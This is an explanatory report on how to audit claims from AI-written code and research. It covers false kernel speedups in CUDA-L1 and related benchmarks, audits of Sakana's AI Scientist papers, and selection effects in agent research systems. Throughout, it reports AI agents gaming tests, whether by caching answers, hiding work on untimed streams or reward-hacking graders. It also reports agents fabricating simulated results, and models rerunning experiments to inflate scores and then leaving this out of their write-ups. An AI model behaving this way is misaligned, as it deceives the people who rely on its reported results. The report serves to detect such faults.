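This fault affected CUDA-L1, a system from DeepReinforce that trains a language model to write faster kernels. DeepReinforce's *CUDA-L1* describes showing the model earlier kernels with their speedups and asking it to work out why the best one is fast. According to Paper Notes' *CUDA-L1*, a third-party summary, 32.8% of the code samples created extra streams that the timer did not measure, which produced a false 18-fold speedup. In the Hugging Face discussion of *CUDA-L1*, an outside reader questioned how the team had measured its results. The team replied that it had fixed a "time synchronization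 issue" and added stronger baselines, including torch.compile.

The abstract of the published *CUDA-L1* reports a mean speedup of 3.12x over the default baselines on KernelBench's 250 tasks, with a median of 1.42x. The median better reflects the speedup on a typical task. There was a timing fault, but nobody has shown that the corrected result is spurious.

Lin and colleagues designed their harness to block this and other timing faults. It waits for all streams to finish and checks that the program has not replaced the timing functions. Before each timed run, it copies the inputs to new memory addresses and clears the GPU's cache, so that the kernel cannot reuse an earlier answer. It fixes the processor's clock speed and runs each submission in a separate process. A language model also reads the code for anything the other checks might miss.

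When they ran their own kernel-writing agents on the benchmark, these defences rejected 589 submissions, or 14.5%. The largest group, 259 kernels, had used a lower numerical precision than the task allowed. Another 134 had replaced timing functions, 100 had hidden work on other streams, and 67 had stored the right answer during the correctness test and returned it during timing. The share of cheating kernels that got through is unknown. The harness also bans extra streams altogether, which excludes some legitimate ways of making a program faster.

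An accurate timer can still give a misleading speedup if the task is too small. The Stanford lab found dozens of KernelBench tasks that took only microseconds, and much of the measured time was spent launching the kernel. In v0.1, it enlarged these tasks to take between 1 and 15 milliseconds, with the ReLU task going from 0.013 to 6.97 milliseconds. Gimlet Labs' *Speeding up PyTorch inference on Apple devices with AI-generated Metal kernels* originally reported a speedup of 1.87x. The company repeated its experiment on v0.1, got 1.22x, and updated its post to include the lower figure, which it described as more accurate. Since v0.1 also corrected other faults, the enlarged tasks may not explain the whole drop.

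#### A team that caught its own error

Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTIC KERNEL OPTIMIZATION*, had AI agents write three kernels for large language models. Early in the project, the agents reported speedups of over 1,000 times on a mixture-of-experts layer, which sends each piece of text to a few of its many subnetworks. The team found the numbers implausible and looked for the cause before publishing. The test harness reused the same input arrays in every run, so the agents wrote code that recognised them and returned a stored answer.

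The team then added rules to every agent's instructions that banned storing answers for particular inputs and reusing results between runs. If a kernel relied on a cache that would also work in practice, the agents had to report its speed with the cache empty and with it full. The final kernel was 92.68 times as fast as plain PyTorch code and about twice as fast as FlashInfer, a library of expert kernels. The organisers of a contest at MLSys, a machine learning conference, measured a speedup of 1.71 over FlashInfer.

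In-house checking worked here, and it began when someone doubted a number. The contest result matters more than the new instructions, because it is easy to follow instructions to the letter while defeating their purpose. In one of Gallego's tasks, the rules barred kernels from having the test's settings built in. The winning kernel instead read the setting at run time and switched to special code if it recognised the value.

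The team's other final results include an average speedup of 1,101x over PyTorch, larger than the number that had alarmed them, for a kernel that selects the 2,048 most relevant tokens from a text. In 69 of the 128 test cases, no text has more than 2,048 tokens, so the kernel can select them all without scoring any, while the PyTorch program still does the full calculation. The shortcut is legitimate and would help in practice, but it makes the average a poor measure of the kernel's speed when it has to score tokens. On the longer texts, the speedups range from 107x to 756x. No one on the team reviewed the kernels' code, and the only official contest score they report is for the mixture-of-experts layer.

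### Using a strong baseline

A speedup can be correct and reproducible and still come from a slow baseline. Zhang and colleagues tested this on KernelBench by having seven language models write five kernels per task and counting each model's fastest correct one. Under the standard protocol, the best model, GPT-5.5, averaged a speedup of 1.43 on an H200 processor. With a better baseline and changed inputs, this fell to 0.88, so its kernels were on average slower than PyTorch.

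The better baseline is PyTorch with TF32 turned on. TF32 is a number format that lets recent Nvidia processors multiply matrices much faster. It is slightly less precise than the usual 32-bit format but accurate enough for most neural networks. PyTorch does not use it for all matrix multiplications by default, so a generated kernel that switches to it looks like a breakthrough, although a user could get the same gain with one line of code.

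On KernelBench's short sequences of operations, correcting the baseline's TF32 setting alone reduced GPT-5.5's speedup from 1.67 to 0.88, and changing the inputs as well reduced it only to 0.85. Across the whole benchmark, the baseline correction alone affected 21.2% of tasks, and the changed inputs alone affected 11.6%. For an outsider with time for only one correction, the baseline is therefore probably the better choice, at least where a task consists mostly of matrix multiplication.

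GPT-5.5 was still faster than PyTorch on 53% of the tasks, so the results don't show that language models cannot beat it. When Zhang and colleagues switched to BF16, for which PyTorch uses the fast hardware by default, GPT-5.5's speedup on the short sequences was 1.63. The models also had no chance to test and revise their kernels, as an AI research system would. However, the study did not use torch.compile, which could have made the baseline stronger.

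The task itself can also make a baseline weak. METR removed KernelBench's poor tasks, including those with nearly constant outputs and some recurrent networks that carried information over from one run to the next. The Stanford lab kept any task that resembled real use, repaired most of the others, and replaced only those it could not fix. For example, it rearranged sequences whose steps cancelled each other out, and made the recurrent networks take their stored state as an input. METR's approach is safer for judging an old result because the remaining tasks are unchanged. A speedup on a repaired task cannot be compared directly with one on the original.

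### Measuring the whole application

Most users care about how fast an application runs, and a single kernel may account for little of its running time. If an operation takes up a share *f* of the total time and a new kernel makes it *s* times as fast, the application speeds up by a factor of

1 ÷ (1 − *f* + *f*/*s*).

Agarwal and colleagues profiled seven applications and estimated that generated kernels could affect between 8.9% and 58.2% of the running time. Even if those kernels took no time, the application would run only 1.10 times as fast at the low end of that range and 2.4 times as fast at the high end. In transformers, the networks behind large language models, 80–86% of the time is spent on matrix multiplication and attention, for which experts have already written excellent kernels. Agarwal and colleagues estimated the realistic gain there at about 1%.

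*FASTKERNELS* (Oliaro, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared the speedups of AI-written kernels tested separately with their speedups in complete models. Five AI agents spent a total of 6,900 hours on 132 operations from 11 models, including language, image and protein models. The baselines were the expert kernels that companies use in practice. Tested separately, four agents' kernels achieved average speedups of 1.6x to 6.6x, depending on the agent and the size of the operation. In complete models, the average was between 0.96x and 1.25x.

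Even these modest figures leave out the kernels that failed. The researchers put each agent's successful kernels into the models in 110 combinations, and only 22 ran correctly without changes. Most of the faulty kernels conflicted with the software that compiles the model or crashed on input sizes missing from the separate tests. Some sets passed every separate test but ruined the model's output, for instance by producing images containing only texture.

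The separate tests also ranked the agents wrongly. In those tests, Anthropic's Claude Code did at least as well on every group of operations as KDA, an agent that uses the same Claude model with an added process for planning and review. On the largest ones, Claude Code's speedup was 4.74 and KDA's was 3.05. But after Oliaro and colleagues removed the faulty kernels, KDA's remaining kernels worked in all 11 models, while Claude Code's worked in only six.

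*RealisticTritonBench* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on 31 tasks taken from real changes to AI software, with a similar result. The models succeeded on 18.71% of the tasks on average, and the software ran at about the same speed as before.

A fast kernel may speed up an application only slightly if its operation takes little of the total running time, so a small gain does not show that the kernel's own speedup was false. Gains were largest where the new kernels did most of the computation, with the image model YOLOv10 reaching 2.2 times its original speed, while language models stayed within 6% of theirs. Testing in an application takes the most resources, but it is the hardest test to pass with a false speedup, because the application has to produce usable results from real requests.

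### Whether a better harness is enough

One view is that these problems arose in early, careless harnesses and that newer ones have largely solved them. Zhang and colleagues provide the best evidence for this. After they corrected the baseline and changed the inputs, 453 kernels were still faster than PyTorch. Two language models reviewed the code of each kernel, and both flagged the same six for apparent cheating. The researchers examined those six and confirmed four, less than 1% of the 453.

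That figure is probably too low for an AI research system. The study counted only kernels that both language models had flagged. More importantly, the models that wrote the kernels got no feedback from the tests, so they could not search for a flaw and build on it. Zhang and colleagues warn that a system that learned which hidden tests it had failed could adjust its kernels to pass them.

Test harnesses have repeatedly missed false speedups. Sakana's harness failed because of leftover memory, and CUDA-L1's because of extra streams. Wafer's kernel then passed defences that the company had built with such cases in mind. Lin and colleagues found submissions containing precompiled machine code, which source-code checks cannot analyse. The Stanford lab writes that when it closes one loophole, new ones appear that are "often even harder to detect". It advises carefully inspecting any high-scoring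 kernel, even after all the automatic checks.

Inspecting the code can also miss errors. One of the wrong results in Gallego's study came from a constant that was off by 5 in about 8.6 billion, and the carry-less multiplication kernel had no suspicious branch for a reader to notice. Only running the kernels on new settings exposed the errors.

Better harnesses remove many false results, as Lin and colleagues' 589 rejections show, but their builders do not rely on them alone. Lin and colleagues also have a person review every kernel before it becomes a new baseline. *CompoundingKernel* (2026) describes a system whose agents never see their official scores, which come from a public leaderboard that runs every submission itself. The agents therefore cannot tune their kernels to the final test, although a flaw in the leaderboard's harness could still let a bad kernel through by accident.

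## How to compare an AI-written paper with its code: the audits of The AI Scientist

Anyone with a suitable GPU can run a published kernel and time it. A research paper is harder to check because it describes experiments the reader has not seen, and its numbers can be accurate while its account of the method is wrong. To find such errors, a reader has to compare the text with the code. Sakana AI's system, The AI Scientist, is well suited to this comparison because the company published the code and several of the papers, its researchers annotated some of those papers line by line, and outsiders ran the system.

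### Three announcements

Sakana AI released the first version of The AI Scientist in August 2024. The company promised that it would automate the whole research process for about $15 a paper, although a person had to supply a working program as a template for the system to modify. In the announcement, the company listed known limitations and some unexpected behaviour, such as the system changing and launching its own execution script.

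The second version needed no template. In 2025 Sakana submitted three of its papers to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. The workshop, "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", invited negative results. The team chose three of about forty ideas, ran the system several times on each, and submitted the best manuscript from each without editing it. Reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions might be AI-generated, but not which ones. They gave one paper scores of 6, 7 and 6 out of 10, above the average acceptance threshold, and scored the other two below it.

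Sakana AI had agreed in advance to withdraw any successful paper. According to *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025), the organisers therefore skipped their final review, in which they could in theory still have rejected the paper. The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference.

In March 2026 *Nature* published *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, which covers both versions. The paper presents the workshop result as a milestone and reports that newer language models produce papers that score higher with the system's automated reviewer.

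### The evaluation at Siegen

In February 2025, Beel, Kan and Baumgart independently tested the first version of The AI Scientist for *An Evaluation of Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research* (2025). They gave it a problem from their own field, recommender systems, which predict what a user will like. The template trained a simple method called FunkSVD on 100,000 film ratings, and the task was to make the training more energy-efficient. Baumgart, a third-year bachelor's student, ran the system with GPT-4o, OpenAI's model from May 2024. The researchers supplied two ideas, and the system generated ten more.

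Five of the twelve experiments failed because the system could not fix its coding errors, and it often cycled through faulty versions of the same program. The other seven led to complete manuscripts, four of which contained wrong or invented numbers, including settings and performance figures. Beel and colleagues do not list each error, so it is unclear how many affected a main result.

One experiment, on e-fold cross-validation, ran without crashing but was invalid. Beel's group had published the method. Ordinary cross-validation divides the data into a fixed number of parts and tests the model on each part in turn. The e-fold version adjusts the number of parts to save computing time. The system planned to try 2, 3, 4 and 5 parts, but its program always used 2. The system also failed to re-run the baseline, and its new method appeared to predict ratings more accurately. Beel and colleagues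 point out that this is impossible, because e-fold cross-validation can save energy but cannot improve the model.

Another manuscript claimed better predictions and a cut in training time from 116 to 115 seconds, but memory use increased. A saving of less than 1% could easily be random variation, and the manuscripts gave no confidence intervals. Even if the saving was real, the manuscript did not explain how a method that used more memory served the goal of saving energy.

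The system classed all twelve ideas as new. One was micro-batching, a standard machine learning technique in which a model updates after each small group of examples. The experiment on it was among the five that failed. The system also classed e-fold cross-validation as new, and its manuscript on the subject cited none of the existing papers that use the same name.

Beel and colleagues still called the system a milestone. The seven manuscripts cost $42 in total, and each took about 3.5 hours of human work, compared with the 20 to 40 hours the researchers estimated an undergraduate would need. They compared the results to the work of an unmotivated undergraduate, which an instructor might pass without looking at the code.

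#### The replication

In *AI Scientist in Practice*, Papoyan repeated the evaluation at the University of Siegen with the same model and dataset. Three of eight experiments failed. The system marked four of its five ideas as new, but all five were already known. Papoyan read the five finished papers and found that some had empty frames with file names in place of plots. None reported repeated runs or error bars.

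Papoyan's study was a student project for a course that Beel helped to teach, so it is not fully independent. It supports the findings about failed experiments and false novelty, but not the one about wrong numbers. Papoyan planned to compare the numbers in each abstract with those in the tables, but gives no count of mismatches and mostly accepts the papers' reported gains.

### MLR-Bench and the invented results

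*MLR-Bench* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) studied fabrication more directly. The benchmark has 201 research tasks based on the topics of machine learning workshops. According to the abstract, coding agents produce fabricated or invalid results, for example in 80% of cases. This figure comes from ten tasks for which Anthropic's Claude Code ran the experiments with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In eight of them, the reported results came from synthetic or placeholder data instead of a real run.

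Two language models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, judged the work after reading the text, the code and the log of the agent's actions. Ten experienced human reviewers also rated papers, but they mostly read only the text and caught fewer fabrications. They did notice some implausible numbers. For example, one reviewer objected that random sampling should score close to 0.5, while the paper reported 0.65.

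A human reviewer doubted one paper's R² scores, which measure how well predictions fit the data, because they were unrealistic. The language-model judge flagged the same results after reading the code. Chen and colleagues found in the log that the agent had tried and failed to run the experiment, then generated simulated results, which the paper presented as findings. Agents did this even when explicitly instructed not to fabricate results. A completion check that only looks for a result file would pass such a run.

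The 80% figure is based on the judgements of language models, which were not always consistent. When the two judges compared the soundness of papers by The AI Scientist's second version and by Chen and colleagues' own system, Gemini scored them 5.0 and 2.0 respectively, while Claude scored them 2.4 and 5.6. A specific line in a log is therefore much better evidence than a judge's score.

In a further analysis, the two models listed suspected faults in ten papers from each system, with evidence, and human annotators confirmed or rejected them. More than half of each system's papers contained invented results, and more than half described methods that the code did not implement. Each of these faults appeared in almost all of the papers by The AI Scientist. The annotators checked only what the models had flagged, so they could have missed other faults.

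Researchers can legitimately use synthetic data if they run a real experiment on it and say that it is synthetic. In the traced case, the agent made up the outcome of an experiment that had never worked.

### Checking the workshop paper step by step

Readers can compare text, code and results in the same way for any AI-written paper whose files are public. The comparison has five steps. The paper that passed review at the ICLR workshop is a good example because Sakana's researchers published their own inspection of it. Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2025) included the full paper, with margin comments and a code review, in their technical report on the second version of The AI Scientist.

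The paper is about whether neural networks can handle new combinations of familiar parts. For example, a network that has seen 3 + 4 and 7 × 2 in training should be able to work out 3 × 7. The system added a training penalty meant to encourage this and tested it on short arithmetic expressions. The paper concludes that the penalty did not help and sometimes did harm.

#### Listing the claims

The first step is to list every claim in the paper that the code or the results could contradict, including claims about how the method works, where the data came from, which settings the experiments used and how the results compare. The table lists eight claims from the workshop paper and what the code and figures show about each.

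| Claim in the paper | Code or figures |
|---|---|
| The penalty acts on the network's hidden states | It acts on the input embeddings |
| The test expressions did not occur in training | Most of them did |
| Some expressions are nested | None are |
| An attention layer leaves accuracy about the same | Accuracy rises from about 84% to 100% |
| Larger embeddings do not consistently help | Accuracy rises and then levels off |
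| The network uses ReLU | It does not |
| Dropout rates include 0.2 | The rate was 0.3 |
| Penalty weights include 0.3 and 0.7 | The experiments used 0.01 instead of these |

The last three errors probably matter little to the conclusion, but they would mislead anyone trying to repeat the experiment. The first, second and fourth affect what the paper can claim.

#### Finding the code for each claim

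Next, the reader looks for the code behind each claim. The easiest way to trace a number is to start with the file that stores it and work back to the program that wrote the file. If that program generates the number at random or has it hard-coded, no experiment produced it. This check would have exposed the simulated results in Chen and colleagues' example.

The workshop paper passes this test for its main results, because a real program trains the network and measures its accuracy. No code supports the claim about ReLU.

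#### Comparing the method as described with the method as run

The network in the workshop paper is an LSTM, which reads an expression one character at a time and updates a running memory, called its hidden state. According to the paper, the penalty is

*L* = [1 ÷ (*T* − 1)] × Σ ‖*h*_(*t*+1) − *h*_*t*‖²,

where *h*_*t* is the hidden state after character *t* and *T* is the number of characters. The penalty is large when the memory changes a lot from one character to the next.

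The code instead applies the formula to the embeddings. An embedding is the list of numbers that represents a character before the LSTM reads it, and it is the same wherever the character appears. For the expression 3 + 5, the program penalises the difference between the embeddings of "3" and "+", and between those of "+" and "5". Over many expressions, this pulls the embeddings of the digits towards those of the operators and so towards each other, which makes the digits harder to tell apart. That alone could explain why a strong penalty reduced accuracy. The experiment did not test the method in the paper, because the penalty does not directly limit how the LSTM's memory changes.

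The data has a more serious problem. The paper describes a training set of 1,000 random expressions and a test set of 200 "not seen during training". But the program that Yamada and colleagues printed simply picks two digits from 1 to 9 and an operator, and nothing in it keeps the two sets apart. With addition and multiplication, there are only 9 × 9 × 2 = 162 possible expressions. The chance that a given expression never appears in 1,000 random draws is

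(161/162)^1000 ≈ 0.002.

About 99.8% of the test questions would therefore have appeared in training. With all four operators, there are 324 expressions and the figure is still about 95%.

Yamada and colleagues generated the data ten times and reported an average overlap of about 57%. They probably counted each repeated test expression only once, because a random test set of 200 contains about 115 different expressions, and 115 ÷ 200 is 57.5%. If so, their figure greatly understates the overlap.

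On either count, the experiment could not answer the paper's question, because it mostly measured how well the network had learned expressions it had already seen. A proper test would keep certain combinations, such as 7 × 8, out of the training data and use only those for testing.

The same step would have exposed the faulty e-fold experiment at Siegen. The plan called for four different settings, and the code contained one.

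#### Re-running one result

A reader who can re-run only one result should choose the one that matters most to the conclusion or looks most surprising. In the workshop paper, that is the perfect score of the network with an attention layer, which lets the network weigh all the characters of an expression when it answers.

Yamada and colleagues re-ran this experiment and confirmed the reported result: the network with attention again got 100%, compared with 85% for the ordinary LSTM. When they replaced the digits with the numbers from 10 to 19, the network with attention fell to 56% and the ordinary LSTM to 0%. They concluded that the original task had been too easy.

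The second test made the arithmetic harder but did not fix the overlap. Ten numbers and two operators give only 200 expressions, so 1,000 random draws cover over 99% of them. Re-running a program shows whether it produces the published number but not whether the test was fair, so it does not replace reading the code.

#### Reading the conclusion against the results

The last step is to cover up the text, work out what each table or figure shows, and compare that with the stated conclusion. It needs no code, so a reader who has only the paper can still do it.

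In the workshop paper, the text and the caption both describe the two networks as similarly accurate, although the figure shows one of them at 100%. The text then suggests that the network's difficulties may come from "deeper architectural limitations", but in the paper's own results, adding one layer removed the errors completely. Yamada and colleagues thought that the conclusion in the text had influenced the caption, which would explain why both contradict the figure.

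One of the rejected workshop papers, on mislabelled training data, has similar errors. Its text gives an accuracy of 85% where the figure shows 75%, and the learning-rate schedule it describes differs from the one in the code. At Siegen, this step would have caught the experiment that was meant to save energy but saved one second and used more memory.

#### What the reviewers and the team concluded

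The workshop reviewers did not notice that the penalty acted on the wrong part of the network. One of them, who reported high confidence, repeated the paper's mistake by summarising the method as a penalty on the hidden state, and praised the experiments for revealing why the penalty had failed. These responses were reasonable given the text, but they show that acceptance at a workshop is weak evidence about the code.

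Sakana's team looked at the code before submitting. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* lists correct implementation of the proposed idea among the criteria for choosing the three papers. But the original idea specified only "a compositional regularization term", not which part of the network it should act on. Code can match an idea this vague and still contradict the equation in the finished paper, so auditors have to compare the code with the paper as well as with the original idea.

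After their inspection, Yamada and colleagues still considered the paper technically sound and a borderline accept for the workshop, though not good enough for the main conference. That assessment is too generous, because the paper's main claim concerns expressions the network has not seen, and nearly all of its test expressions had probably been in the training data. Its negative result may well be true, but the experiment does not support it. Sakana deserves credit for publishing the code and a detailed criticism of its own system's paper, which made it possible to find these errors.

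### How far the findings apply

The samples are small. If the seven Siegen manuscripts were a random sample, finding four faulty ones would be consistent with a true rate of 18% to 90%. For eight of ten in MLR-Bench, the range is 44% to 97%. The Siegen manuscripts also shared one template, one dataset and one language model, so they are weak evidence about other subjects, as Beel and colleagues acknowledge. The studies are strong evidence that such errors occur and that the systems' own checks miss them, but they do not provide a reliable error rate.

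Defenders of the system can also object that the evaluators used cheap models. The Siegen evaluators spent about $6 a paper. Chen and colleagues spent $1.88 a paper running the second version of The AI Scientist with OpenAI's small o4-mini model, and they made only one attempt per task. Sakana used a different combination of models for its workshop papers and picked the best of several attempts. This is a fair objection to the high fault rates in the Siegen and Chen studies, but it does not explain the errors in the workshop paper, which Sakana's researchers produced with their preferred settings and selected by hand.

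Sakana has also been open about the system's limits. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* lists incorrect implementations of the main idea, errors in experiments and inaccurate citations among the system's common failures, and says that the system does not consistently reach even workshop standard. So the critics did not uncover something the company had denied, but readers cannot tell from a general warning which claims in a particular paper are wrong.

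All these results are from systems built in 2024 and 2025. Current models are far better at programming, so failed runs like those at Siegen are probably much rarer now. The evidence that the papers have improved is weaker. In *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, scores rise steadily with newer models, but they come from an automated reviewer that reads only the finished paper. A model could raise its score by writing more convincingly, without describing its code more accurately. The many integrity failures in Kim and colleagues' 2026 benchmark suggest that newer agents still make errors of this kind.

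## How to find gains that come from selection, chance or leaked data

A number can match the code and the run log and still mislead. Suppose an AI research system trains the same model 20 times, changing only the random seed, which sets the model's starting weights and the order of its training examples. The scores differ slightly by luck. If the system compares the highest score with an ordinary run of the baseline, the paper shows an improvement. Tracing the number to its source won't reveal the problem because, unlike a misattributed number, it comes from the experiment the paper describes.

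### The best of many equal runs

Say the scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points. The best of *n* runs lies below a given value only if all *n* runs do, so the chance of that is the single-run chance raised to the power *n*. The expected lead of the best run over the true average is then

lead = *s* × *c*_*n*, where *c*_*n* = ∫ *z* · *n* φ(*z*) Φ(*z*)^(*n*−1) d*z*.

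Here *s* is the standard deviation, φ is the standard normal density, and Φ(*z*) is the chance that a run scores less than *z* standard deviations above the average. For 20 runs, *c*_*n* is 1.87, so the best run has an expected gain of 0.93 points even though nothing has improved.

| Runs | Expected gain of the best run | Chance that the best run is at least 1 point up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2% |
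| 5 | 0.58 | 11% |
| 10 | 0.77 | 21% |
| 20 | 0.93 | 37% |
| 100 | 1.25 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 1.62 | Almost 100% |

Most of the false gain comes from the first few runs, so a system can produce one without a huge search. An ordinary significance test won't detect it. A single run would show a gain of 0.93 points by chance only about 3% of the time, which passes the usual 5% threshold, but the best of 20 runs would show it nearly half the time.

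In a real search the candidates also differ in quality, but the table shows how much luck could contribute. To use it, the reader needs to know how much scores vary between identical runs. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured this variation for AI agents that fix software bugs. They ran each of twelve configurations ten times on the same 500 tasks, and the best and worst runs of each configuration differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Setting the temperature to zero, which in theory makes a model give the same answer every time, did not remove the variation.

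Many of these configurations had a standard deviation of about 1.5 points. Someone who ran one such agent ten times and published the best run could expect to report a gain of 2.3 points, about the size of improvement that Bjarnason and colleagues warn may be noise.

### Four tests of two research systems

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026), in *The more you automate, the less you see*, tested whether AI research systems produce such gains in practice. They studied the second version of The AI Scientist and Agent Laboratory, another open-source system that plans, runs and writes up machine learning experiments. They invented a task to make sure that the underlying language models had not seen it before. Each example is a row of coloured shapes, which is accepted or rejected according to a hidden rule. A rule might require exactly three triangles, a red shape in fourth place, an even number of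 squares, and a triangle before the first circle. The research system has to develop a method that learns the rule.

#### Choice of benchmark

In the first test, the systems were asked to choose four of 20 datasets, which varied in difficulty and were randomly named and ordered. Each dataset came with a best known score, which was higher for easier datasets.

Over 80% of Agent Laboratory's selections were the first four datasets on the list, whatever their difficulty. The AI Scientist chose about evenly among the five difficulty levels when it saw no scores, but when it saw them, the share of its choices from the easiest level rose from 18% to 47%. This result covers only the plans that named a dataset, about a third of the total. The bias in those plans is large, and a reader who sees only the four chosen datasets can't detect it.

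#### Data leakage

For the second test, the researchers flipped the correct answers for a random 20% or 30% of the examples without telling the systems. No legitimate method can predict a random flip, so accuracy on the test data should not exceed 80% or 70% respectively, apart from small chance variation. A higher score would suggest that the system had seen the test answers or changed the data.

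Neither system clearly looked at the answers. But in four of 20 runs, The AI Scientist reported accuracies of 97% to 100%, which alone would have suggested leakage. The code showed that it had used only part of the supplied data or generated its own, which made the task easier. Agent Laboratory occasionally did the same, and both systems often failed to disclose it in their papers.

#### Choice of metric

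The third test gave the systems two equally reasonable measures of accuracy, one giving more weight to rows with many different shapes and the other to rows with many different colours. The researchers corrupted the test answers so that one measure came out lower than the other. A system that chose measures to make its method look better would report only the higher one.

When the shape measure came first in the instructions, Agent Laboratory reported it alone in all 20 runs, including runs where the colour measure would have looked better. When the colour measure came first, the system usually reported both. The AI Scientist tended to report both, but in many runs it reported something else instead, such as the training loss. Luo and colleagues found no clear evidence of deliberate gaming. An arbitrary choice of measure can still favour the new method, and a reader cannot tell from the paper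 that another measure was available.

#### Selection after the fact

The last test revealed the clearest fault. Machine learning researchers normally choose among candidate methods using validation data and keep the test data for a single final measurement. Luo and colleagues took 20 projects, each with five candidates ranked from best to worst, and had the systems select the one to carry forward. They then reversed the order of the test scores, so that the candidate with the best training and validation results had the worst test result, and had the systems choose again. A system that ignored the test scores would have made the same choices.

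Agent Laboratory's preference for the top candidate fell from 78.5% to 43.5%. The AI Scientist never selected the worst candidate in the original condition, but did so in nearly half of the 200 trials after the reversal. This happened because both systems use a language model to score the candidates, and its input includes their test results. The test data therefore becomes part of the search, and chance inflates the final score just as it inflates the best of 20 equal runs.

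The test does not measure how much this inflates the results in a typical paper, because the researchers deliberately made validation and test scores disagree, when they usually agree fairly well. Both systems also ran on language models that are now old. A better model would not necessarily fix the fault, which comes from letting the selector see the test results, but withholding those results would.

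### Whether an auditor can see these faults

Luo and colleagues next tested how well a reader could detect such faults. They assembled equal numbers of faulty and clean projects for each of the four faults and for a fifth, "dataset fabrication", which meant changing or replacing data without disclosing it. They then gave a language model specific rules for detecting each fault and had it audit the projects.

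The auditor classified 53.7% of the cases correctly when it had only the paper, compared with 50% for guessing. When it also had the logs and code, it classified 81.5% correctly. Its F1 score, which combines the share of faults found with the share of alarms that are correct, rose from 0.42 to 0.81. These figures are from the version that *PNAS* published in October 2026.

Because half the cases were faulty, the accuracy and F1 score are enough to roughly estimate the auditor's error rates. Given only the paper, the auditor caught about a third of the faulty projects and wrongly flagged about a quarter of the clean ones. Given all the files, it caught almost 80% and wrongly flagged about 16%. Flagged projects still need checking by hand, because if only one project in ten were faulty, about two-thirds of the flags would be wrong.

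The experiment also made the auditor's work easier by specifying which fault to look for. The researchers planted the cases of leakage and metric misuse because the systems had produced no clear ones. Accuracy may be much lower on faults that nobody has thought to write a rule for. The comparison does show that the missing information is in the logs and code, and that even a careful reading of the paper can't replace it.

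### Newer models that reran their experiments

Stronger models have also used repetition to improve their scores. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes InnovationEval, a test by the research group Epoch AI. The test asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 to invent a better way to train a language model after its initial training. Each had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access. Epoch AI compared their methods with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. It came from a recent paper that neither model had seen.

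Judged generously, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human technique's gain. But it made training much slower, and part of the gain came from outside the scope of the task. At a similar training time, the part within scope achieved 15% of the human technique's gain. The drop from 35% to 15% reflects both problems, so it doesn't show how much was due to selection alone. Fable 5's method brought no improvement, although its write-up claimed one.

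Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs and benefited from the random variation between them. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (copies of a model saved during training). In the transcripts, both models recognised that the reruns would falsely raise their scores. Fable 5 mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol did not mention them. Anyone reading the logs could see why the runs were made as well as how many there were.

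Owen and Bye leave open whether the models meant to cheat or were confused, but the result needs the same correction either way. The evidence comes from a single research problem, so it shows that a capable model may identify the statistical fault and report the number anyway, but not how often this happens. Newer models that had probably seen the paper in training did better but didn't match its result. The best of them, GPT-6 Astra, based its method on a partial reconstruction of the human technique and did not mention this.

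### Gains inside a search loop

A search that repeatedly keeps the highest scorer can turn noise into what looks like steady progress. Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *The Resolution Hypothesis*, studied searches that improve an AI agent by rewriting its prompts, stored instructions or surrounding software, while the language model itself stays fixed. They ran seven such methods a total of 1,030 times and scored the results repeatedly, which let them separate two kinds of luck:

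variance of a reported score = σ² + τ².

The first term, σ², is the variation in a finished agent's score when it repeats the same test. The second, τ², is the variation in true quality between agents that the same method produces in different runs. Testing one agent many times reduces the first term but gives no information about the second.

With one search and one test, the standard deviation was typically between 1.7 and 4.1 percentage points, depending on the benchmark. In 171 published results from nine papers, the winning method led its closest competitor by a median of 3.4 points. Only six of those results averaged over more than one search, and none gave an estimate of the variance. Many of the published rankings could therefore have been different if the searches and tests had been repeated.

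The noise also affects choices within the search. Zeng and colleagues tested several ways of picking the better of two candidate instructions on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks for agents. A single trial run picked correctly 49.7% of the time, and language models acting as judges did so between 45% and 49% of the time. Each round keeps whichever version happened to score highest, so the recorded scores rise while the agents do not improve.

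When the researchers took the best of 100 candidate instructions for each task, the estimated success rate was 61.8%, compared with 49.2% for a single random candidate. They then calculated the success rate the same procedure would give if all 100 candidates were equally good. The real candidates beat that rate by only about 3.4 points, so some were better than others, but roughly nine points of the 12.6-point gain came from picking the highest score.

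Some published gains, of between 10 and 40 points, were far too large to be chance. Most turned out to be reward hacking, which repeating the tests would not have exposed. Adding a single sentence, such as one telling the agent to use the only answer format the grader accepted, typically reproduced 90% of the gain. When Zeng and colleagues repaired the graders and scored the same agents again, the median gain fell from 17.6 points to 0.8.

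The coin-flip result comes from Terminal-Bench, the noisiest of the four main benchmarks, so selection may work better elsewhere. The result also doesn't apply to searches with an exact score, such as AlphaEvolve's search for large graphs, where the harness can compute the wrong score but the score doesn't vary by chance.

### Evidence that the gains are often real

*Grow a Research World for AI-Scientists* (Lu, Konan and Liu, 2026) reaches a much more favourable conclusion. Its Scientist World project uses AI agents to turn published machine learning papers into research tasks. The agents reproduce a paper's method, usually on a smaller scale, and a new system then tries to beat it. Across the first 1,000 tasks, the strongest systems beat the human researchers' method 74% of the time.

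The design guards against several of the faults above. Each task has a visible set of tests and a held-out set of about the same size. The rules can fix the size of the model, the amount of data and the computing budget, so a system cannot win just by using more of them. The average task has 32 measurements from about three experiments. Averaging over many measurements reduces noise, and by Zeng and colleagues' reasoning, a search should make real progress when the noise is small compared with the possible improvements.

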